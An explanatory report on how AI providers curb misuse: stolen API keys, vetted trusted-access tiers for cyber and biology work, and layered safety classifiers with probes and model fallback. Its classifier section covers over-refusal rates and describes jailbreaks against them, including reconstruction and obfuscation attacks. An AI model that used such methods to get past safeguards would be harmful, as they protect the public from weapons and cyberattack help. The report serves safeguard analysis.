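Rate limits are a poor defence against stolen keys. In one case the attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or a little over 1,000 a minute. That is about a quarter of the request limit on Anthropic's Start tier for Fable 5.2, although long prompts would have hit the token limit first. Another attacker created and soon deleted accounts inside the victim's cloud while watching the billing page to measure the damage. A mixer also hides its customers from the provider, which sees one company's account becoming busier. If a mixer's customer asks for malware, the provider's warning goes to the victim.

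Other reports describe similar businesses. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers a marketplace that sold access at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90%. Okta sells login security and Google sells incident response, so both stand to gain if readers are alarmed. Mandiant's cases are also limited to those serious enough for a company to call in specialists. They show that large thefts happen and that a resale market exists, but not what share of customers lose keys or what share of misuse involves stolen access.

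Thieves can find many working keys on public websites. The study *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 of them, for 14 popular online services. Some cloud companies look for exposed keys and disable them automatically.

### What customers can do

The cheapest protection is a hard cap set a little above normal spending. Tom's Hardware reports that one account usually cost about $180 a month until a thief ran up $82,314. A $500 hard cap that took effect promptly would have prevented nearly all of that. But a thief who uses up the allowance can take the customer's product offline, possibly until the next month. A firm with many users may reasonably prefer an alert and a person on call.

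An alert needs a sensible baseline. On the $180 account, a warning at ten times normal use would have gone off at $1,800. OpenAI can notify customers of sustained use near a rate limit, but a thief on a high tier may never come near it. METR's normal use was large and irregular, so total volume was a weak signal. It has since added spending alerts where possible, begun monitoring individual keys for unusual use and worked to remove meaningless alarms. Sugue reports that Google advises, among other things, treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident. For a company with no previous AI traffic, such an activation is a much clearer signal than a rise in traffic.

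Separate keys help a customer find the source of a leak and shut it off without stopping everything else. But providers mostly apply limits to projects or organisations, so each product also needs its own project or workspace with its own cap. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute that limits one workspace to 30,000, so that 10,000 always remain for the others. Customers can also restrict a key to the models it needs, which makes the key worth less to a reseller if those models are cheap.

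Rotation means replacing keys regularly so that a stolen one stops working. It must be frequent to help, and replacing keys every three months would probably not have interrupted a three-week theft. It also fails if the thief can read the new key. METR's attacker had added a way to get back into the server, so a new key on the same machine would have been just as exposed. METR shut the server down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It has since shortened the life of its credentials.

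Customer organisations can also set limits for their own end users, which the provider often cannot do. OpenAI recommends giving each user a daily, weekly or monthly allowance, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. It also recommends requiring users to log in and limiting the length of answers. Without such measures, one person with a script can use up everyone else's allowance on the coding assistant.

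### The cost to heavy users

Honest customers also hit these limits, most often when they are growing quickly. Under a growth limit, a product that suddenly becomes popular looks much like a stolen key that has just gone on sale. The newest models also have the tightest limits. Anthropic's Start tier allows a quarter as many tokens per minute for Fable 5.2 as for Claude Opus 5.5, which matters to anyone who works with long documents or large programs.

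Small details in how providers count usage can waste part of a developer's allowance. OpenAI counts the larger of the request's estimated length and the longest answer it permits, so developers who set a high maximum reach their limit sooner. For output, Anthropic counts only the tokens the model produces. OpenAI also counts failed requests, so software that repeatedly retries immediately can be locked out for longer.

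Planning is harder still when the figures are not public or not guaranteed. Google shows customers their exact request limits only in their own accounts. In *Clarification on Gemini API Requests Per Day (RPD) Limits* (Pasaribu), a developer planning his capacity asked for the daily limits of the three paid tiers, and the reply told him to check his own project. Google and Anthropic both describe their limits as maximums that they do not promise to deliver. Large customers can negotiate higher limits, and OpenAI sells reserved capacity to businesses that regularly hit its growth limit. But a small firm with an unexpected success usually has to request an increase while its users are already seeing errors.

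## Checking who the user is and granting access in tiers

A customer's payment history is poor evidence of what they will do with a model, and the wording of their requests is often inconclusive. For the most dangerous kinds of work, providers therefore also check who the user is.

Trusted access is a compromise between blocking ambiguous requests from everyone, which obstructs defenders, and allowing them from everyone, which helps attackers. The provider offers looser safeguards or stronger models to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, so a bank's security team can get an answer that an anonymous user cannot.

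### What a provider can verify

Providers can check a person's identity fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for an original government photo ID, sometimes with a selfie, and reject scans and digital IDs. This goes further than the safety identifier, which tells a customer's users apart without naming them. Organisations are also easy to look up, because governments keep registers of them. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may compare an applicant's details with business-registration or tax records. Account security is even easier to check, since software can test whether a user signs in with an approved device.

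Purpose is harder to establish. Applicants describe their work, and the provider can look for a track record, such as professional certificates or public credit for finding flaws. A track record is only a rough guide to what someone will do next.

Authorisation for a particular target is the hardest thing to check. Permission to test a system is usually a private agreement with its owner, and it may cover only certain machines for a few days. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a routine check of these agreements in its guidance to applicants. OpenAI has users agree to a policy that forbids security work without permission or beyond what the owner allowed. Anthropic asks companies' own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

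### From an ID check to Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization check in April 2025. Passing it gave API users access to advanced models and extra features, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Despite the name, the check relied on a person's government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation. This made it harder to open many accounts, but it gave OpenAI no information about an applicant's line of work. The current version can include a separate check of the business, depending on the product.

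In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could prove their identity to have less of their security work blocked, and teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Willison (2026), an independent developer, noted that Persona processed the photos of people's IDs. In April, OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less security work.

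By May there were three levels of access: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with two linked requests. In the first, a defender asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw, to check a repair. The standard model declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to find out whether a system ran an affected version. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

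In the second request, the user asked the model to run the attack against a live address. This time GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to plan a check of only the systems the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built what the user asked for and tested it on the practice server.

The second request, as OpenAI published it, named a target but included no evidence that the target's owner had agreed. GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead because OpenAI had already vetted the account. At the top tier, OpenAI's trust in the customer replaces much of the judgement the model would otherwise have to make about the request.

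### Daybreak's two tiers

OpenAI now runs trusted access under the name Daybreak, which also covers its security products. Many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as studying malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and is for authorised attacks and advanced research into security flaws.

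At launch, Blue removed the system-level filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, but left the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on an internal set of advanced requests, including ones about getting past logins and combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

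For this kind of work, removing the filters had almost no effect while the model itself still refused. The figures don't show how much Blue helps with the ordinary defensive tasks it is meant for. They also measure only how often a model complies, not whether OpenAI gives access to the right people.

The Red tier also allows more than OpenAI's earlier descriptions of trusted access might suggest. In May the company said its safeguards would still block approved defenders from certain activities, including credential theft. In August it presented as an improvement that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered a request for a program to get past a Mac's password store and decrypt a browser's cookies, which can hold login sessions. A team hired to imitate criminals may well need such a program, but a thief would too, so much depends on the vetting.

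Each tier's permissions now vary by model. In late November, OpenAI listed reduced refusals under Blue for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, kept their standard safeguards unless the customer had Red. OpenAI says it is working to offer reduced refusals on Astra under Blue. Until it does, customers with only Blue, the lower tier, have to choose between a strong model that may refuse their requests and an older one that is less likely to.

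### Keys, projects and network addresses

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves to the genuine website that it holds a secret, so a fake login page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because OpenAI wants a secret that nobody can copy off the device.

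OpenAI announced this rule for 1 September 2026 and later gave existing users until 1 October. Individuals can lose their approval if they switch off the extra security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. According to OpenAI, users who fix the problem do not regain access automatically but must verify their identity again and go through another review, which may end in refusal. Someone who has lost every way of signing in needs a saved recovery key and must then wait 48 hours.

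Organisations follow a different process. After an organisation gets approval for Red, OpenAI's looser safeguards stay off until an owner of its API organisation turns them on for a project other than the default one. The change can take 15 minutes. The organisation then has to use that project's API key and, for current models, select the Daybreak setting in each request. Without that setting, the standard safeguards generally apply. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a switch serves the same purpose.

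This separation keeps the permissive settings away from the bank's other uses of the model, such as a chatbot for its customers. In June, OpenAI had told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for trusted access. Approval by project is easier for the bank, but it relies more on its administrators to choose the right project.

To use GPT-6 Cyber, the bank also needs separate approval and must send its requests from an internet address on a list agreed in advance, known as an IP allowlist. An API key copied to a computer elsewhere would not work there, but an intruder already inside the bank's network might still be able to use it.

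Daybreak is for internal use only, so the firm that built the coding assistant cannot pass its access on to the programmer who asked about a login page, even if her test is legitimate. Her employer would have to apply directly and would probably need Red, since getting past logins is one of the advanced requests that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always refused under Blue.

### Anthropic's route from Glasswing to three tiers

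Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model so they could secure important software. The organisations included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

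Mythos later became the trusted-access counterpart of the public Fable models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Vetting therefore determines how much of the model's ability a customer can use.

The Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's route for other security professionals, at first offered a single level of reduced safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that, under that system, even approved users could not do work that was almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware. In October Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. The table compares these tiers with Daybreak, using OpenAI's current guidance and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

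| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Studying malware, reviewing code, responding to incidents, checking patches | Review by OpenAI; individuals need an ID check and a hardware key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests and controlled research into flaws | Separate approval from Blue, and again for GPT-6 Cyber |
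| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Blue | ID or business check; a second login step |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Proof of security work, background checks, company-controlled devices; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |

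For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires an established testing firm to provide one item of proof from a list that includes a recognised accreditation and a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

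The number of users is also limited. Every administrator of an API organisation takes up one of the 75 or 25 places, and if the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

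Both companies treat work for clients separately. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers a firm's own systems and independent bug bounty work. A firm that wants to test its clients' systems needs another approval for that service, and its clients may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model. Anthropic restricts clients this way because it considers direct access to a model the riskiest kind, since a malicious user can try to steer it. Its Claude Security product is limited for the same reason. Mythos scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask it to write an attack.

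### Trusted access for biology

Researchers who study viruses or toxins have a similar problem, and providers have mostly responded by vetting institutions. OpenAI's first scheme was for select institutions that already had service agreements with it. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some beneficial research, and said it considered an applicant's biosafety and security controls.

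OpenAI now has separate access routes for different needs in biology. Organisations that want to use its main models for legitimate biology can seek access through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* by describing themselves and their planned uses. Those doing frontier research can seek access to GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model for the life sciences. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* covers vetted developers and government partners building defences against biological threats.

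Anthropic was slower to offer an equivalent. Its revised biology safeguards for Fable 5 still sent dual-use requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and promised to fix this through trusted access. Mythos 5.1 has since become available to vetted users in the life sciences. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't extend to biology, so a hospital's penetration testers still face the normal biology safeguards.

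No single owner can authorise research on a dangerous virus in the way that a system's owner can authorise a penetration test. An institution's own controls on its laboratories and staff therefore matter more in biology, which probably explains why OpenAI asks about them. This makes it harder for capable scientists outside well-run institutions to qualify.

### Verified people without permission, and thieves with verified accounts

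A provider that has checked someone's passport knows whom to hold responsible, which should deter some offenders. But a properly certified tester can still point a model at a system outside her contract, and to the provider this would look like approved work. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether their work is authorised. Its current safeguards include monitoring and legal attestations, which help mainly after someone has broken the rules.

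A thief who takes over a trusted account gains all of its privileges. Hardware keys protect well against stolen passwords and fake login pages. They protect less well when criminals persuade users to copy out the data from a session they have already opened, as Google's investigators found. API keys are another weak point because software uses them without a person signing in.

Anthropic is phasing out API keys in response. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow none. The two higher tiers already require customers to disable API keys. Customers' software will instead have to get short-lived credentials by proving its identity through the system it runs on. A seven-day limit might have interrupted the three-week theft from METR, but even short-lived credentials are exposed if an intruder controls the machine that requests them.

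### When the check itself goes wrong

OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. It told them "This was our error" and apologized. The company did not describe the fault in its notice or say how many people were affected. It judged the new applications under its current rules, so people could lose access permanently despite having done nothing wrong.

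Ordinary failures can be hard to correct as well. In the forum thread *"Organization could not be verified"*, a user reported that OpenAI's earlier check had rejected his valid ID twice and then locked him out of further attempts. Another got through after OpenAI reset his check and he invited a second account to his organisation. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a result or explain the checks behind it, because a fraudster could otherwise persuade them to reverse a rejection or learn what to fake next time. But this leaves genuine applicants with no way to find out what went wrong, and whether they can try again depends on the particular check.

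People who use a model through another company's product may have no obvious place to apply for access. In *Cyber blocks*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that Anthropic had told him to request access from Cursor. Cursor replied that it was still working on this and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic now lets platforms that support the programme give their users an enrolment link, which solves the problem only for users of those platforms.

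Approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. The newsletter considered the block correct because Claude could not yet know who the researcher was. Judging from early cases, it also suspected that Anthropic favoured people with public work tied to a specific organisation.

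### Privacy and smaller defenders

Anthropic now also checks the identity of some Claude users outside the security programmes. It may ask for ID when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine platform checks. TechRadar reported that some users worried about how the company might store and use their data. Security researchers who work under pseudonyms have another reason to object, because the check links their legal name to an account that may contain sensitive work.

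Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* addresses several of these concerns. Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic does not keep copies, though its staff can view the records when needed, such as to handle an appeal. Anthropic does not train models on the data or share it for marketing. These limits are useful, but Persona still has the images, and Anthropic will disclose data when a valid legal process requires it. Users who refuse the check cannot use whatever it unlocks.

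Vetting also tends to favour large organisations, which already have much of what Anthropic asks of an in-house red team, such as a security certificate from an outside auditor or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. They can also afford managed devices and staff to run the access controls. A freelance penetration tester cannot apply for the higher tiers as an individual at either company. If she set up a one-person firm, it could qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit in its name, but not by having two certified testers.

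OpenAI replies that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It says it wants clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, so that legitimate defenders of any size can qualify. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software and accepts individual researchers and volunteer maintainers into Defense Access.

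These measures deal with cost better than with eligibility. A subsidy helps a small water company that OpenAI has approved, but not a freelancer whom the rules exclude from Red. OpenAI also promises objective criteria, but this is hard to reconcile with how it weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community and does not explain individual identity decisions. Anthropic publishes much more about the evidence it wants, though it can also withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

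Anthropic can exclude applicants for reasons other than size. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says the company also considers an applicant's legal environment, including whether someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models, while every new applicant goes through the review with the US government. A foreign electricity company applying for this access to have its grid tested therefore depends partly on the US government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad.

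## Classifiers that block or reroute requests as they arrive

Most people who use a frontier model never go through vetting, so the provider has to judge each of their requests while they wait, using the text and whatever it knows about the account. Providers make most of these judgements with safety classifiers. Anthropic can run several at the same time, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm.

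### From a request to a score

A classifier produces a score, and the provider acts when the score passes a threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how Anthropic calculates such scores for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built their system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic later modelled the Fable models' cyber classifiers on this approach.

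The first stage is a probe. As the main model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant. This gives a raw score, z, which the probe converts into an estimated probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of −4 gives about 2%, 0 gives 50% and 4 gives 98%. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has to calculate the activations anyway. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model used as the classifier.

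The probe produces a score at every token in the question and then the answer, and one odd word can make the score spike. To avoid blocking people over single words, the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. In live use, it keeps a running average in which recent tokens count most.

Judging unfinished text makes training harder because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same ordinary chemistry question and only one moves on to nerve gas. Conventional training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless. The researchers instead concentrated training on the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless and raise its score when the conversation turns harmful.

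If the running score passes the first threshold, the exchange goes to a small Claude model that Anthropic has retrained as a classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two raw scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the second classifier 45%. If the probe's score is 2 (88%) and the classifier's is −4 (2%), the result is −0.7, or about 33%. Whether that blocks the answer depends on Anthropic's final threshold.

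### What a flag sets off

The mildest action is to log the classifier's score and let the answer continue. The user notices nothing, and offline monitoring can later combine the score with others from the same account. A provider can also add instructions that steer the answer, hold the answer for another check, refuse the request, or switch to a weaker model.

Anthropic refuses requests that try to extract a model's internal reasoning, which is useful for distillation. It reroutes requests on most other flagged subjects to another model. Anthropic currently sends flagged cyber requests from the Fable models to Opus 4.8, and those about biology, chemistry or frontier AI development to Opus 5.

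The stronger Opus models also have fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 has lighter biology safeguards because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long research projects that could create serious risk. The limit depends on the model's ability as well as the request, so a toxicologist may get an answer from Opus 5 that two stronger models would not give.

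After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The flagged message is still in the conversation, so it may trigger the classifier again unless the user edits it. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals, even when the user receives no output. It charges for those involving biology, distillation and frontier AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says these categories have its lowest false-alarm rates. Cyber requests blocked before any output are free, which suggests that Anthropic is less confident in its cyber classifiers.

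### Constitutional classifiers and their successors

This line of research began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what a classifier should allow and block, separate from the document that describes Claude's character. It might allow chemistry homework but forbid instructions for making a banned chemical weapon. Anthropic used these rules to generate many artificial examples and trained the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

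Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the answer as the model generated it. The first prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an updated version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

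Attackers found two ways around it, both of which exploited the fact that it checked inputs and outputs separately. In a reconstruction attack, they scattered pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and asked the model to reassemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, they got the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings". The output classifier could not decode the answer without seeing the question.

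These tricks also made the model perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The researchers' remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and finally replaced that cheaper classifier with the probe. To compare the systems, they asked testers to find a single method that would get answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and they scored its answers as at least half as complete as an unguarded model's.

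| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. Even if the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage system without a probe, testers making 198,000 attempts would find one vulnerability or none about half the time. The systems are also harder to compare because the researchers changed the guarded model, and some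 of the questions and payments to testers, between rounds.

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 2025 system's 0.38%. But the researchers' later version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and the final system's rate was about a third lower than that. The final system refused slightly more requests than the two-stage system without a probe.

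No tester in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against either two-stage system. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, but this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 99% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. A second, more expensive check examines only the flagged sessions. It confirms 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

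| Stage | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the first check | 99 | 99,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Confirmed by the second check | 94 | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |

If the provider acted on the first check alone, it would block about 100,000 sessions to stop 99 malicious ones. The second check reduces the number of harmless sessions blocked by 99% but misses five more malicious ones. It runs on only 1% of sessions, so even if it costs 20 times as much per session as the first check, it raises the total cost by a fifth.

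Combining two checks works only if they make different mistakes. If the second check wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless sessions it received, about 10,000 harmless sessions would remain, and only one confirmed session in 107 would be malicious. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed with a separate classifier less often than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, which helps explain why the probe and classifier worked so well together.

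The rates in this example are invented, but Anthropic's published rates lead to a similar result. On live Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, 10 million requests would produce about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If 100 of the 10 million were malicious and the system refused every one, 98% of the refusals would still be mistakes.

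### Thresholds and the safety margin

A provider can still have good reason to block a request that is probably harmless. If F is the cost of blocking a harmless request and M is the cost of answering a harmful one, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is greater than:

F / (F + M)

If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In the example, the sessions flagged by the first check have almost exactly that chance. For help with a biological weapon, the ratio could be far higher than 1,000.

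Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a second reason for the safety margin, which is that it absorbs some jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks move the boundary only slightly, so the attacker gets answers only to requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak goes further and unlocks one dangerous task, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Fallback reduces F, because a user who gets an answer from Opus loses less than one who gets a refusal. This lowers the probability at which blocking becomes worthwhile, so a wide margin is easier to justify. But F varies greatly between users. A student may hardly notice a switch to Opus, while a security team responding to a break-in could lose valuable time.

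### Who Fable 5's classifiers affected

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's deliberately cautious safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 0.05%, but of requests rather than sessions. At that rate, if blocks were independent, a coding session with 100 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Fable 5's classifiers also covered many more subjects, so the two figures are weak evidence of which system was more accurate.

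Users' experiences also differ widely from the average. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could lose access to Fable 5 in almost every session while a novelist never noticed the classifiers.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* includes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported a switch on the first turn of essentially every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, even when he had typed only "hello!". Anthropic's classifiers also check material the user did not type, such as saved memory. This might explain the switch, but the article does not establish the cause. Anthropic had admitted only that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, not that they blocked "Hello", so the headline is wrong.

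Security professionals had similar trouble. Examples of cyber and biology blocks spread online within hours of the launch, and *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said the filters seemed "quite sensitive". In July, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards, Anthropic deployed a retrained cyber classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging even more often. Anthropic still tells security users to expect high fallback rates on the Fable models.

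Rerouting also kept independent testers from measuring the model on its own. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall result was 22.0%, below the 24.0% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Customers need the overall figure to judge how well the product works, but it understates what the underlying model can do.

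Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers on openly offensive work with 410 trials of ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build attacks on the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 trials (99.3%). The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the classifiers often needed to process a good deal of the work before flagging it. Anthropic did not use this test to measure how the classifiers handled attempts at evasion.

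In its September announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cyber safeguards. It also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that lets the model look for flaws in source code, and allowing requests that used to be blocked reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at recognising harm.

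### The biology rewrite

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months to refine one classifier. Harmful biology requests are difficult to distinguish from legitimate ones. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

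In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The limits on dual-use research stayed in place, but people could ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help them study biology with far fewer interruptions.

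Anthropic published much less about whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. It said it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger for harmful and dual-use research biology content". It did not say in the announcement how many harmful requests it tested, what share got through, or whether anyone tried to jailbreak the new version. It mentioned outside experts only as reviewers of the new rules.

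The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. If 1,000 sessions used to fall back and 150 now do, the other 850 might all have been harmless, or a few might have been ones the classifier was meant to stop. A convincing test would be to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publish what each missed. Even if a classifier missed none, the test would need about 300 independent requests of a given kind to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for that kind is below 1%.

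In September, Anthropic said the biology safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. The two measures could be close if nearly all the earlier fallbacks were on simple questions, but Anthropic did not explain the change.

Anthropic published more evidence for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers a month after the biology rewrite. The system card reports that they reached the maximum score on a set of harmful examples from each blocked category, and that they blocked fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's classifiers but more than Opus 5's. This evidence also has a weakness, because Anthropic used a language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive. If that model and the classifiers misjudge the same kinds of request, the test will miss some errors.

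### OpenAI's additional checks

OpenAI also uses a first check that takes little compute, followed by a more careful one. In the OpenAI biology system that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the first stage only decides whether the content is about biology, while the first stage of their own system looks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. The difference has since narrowed, because the probe in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards sends anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to the next stage.

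When OpenAI pauses a response for a further check, the user receives it late if it passes, and OpenAI may withhold it if it fails. Anthropic's fallback usually gives the user an answer without a pause for review, but the answer comes from a weaker model.

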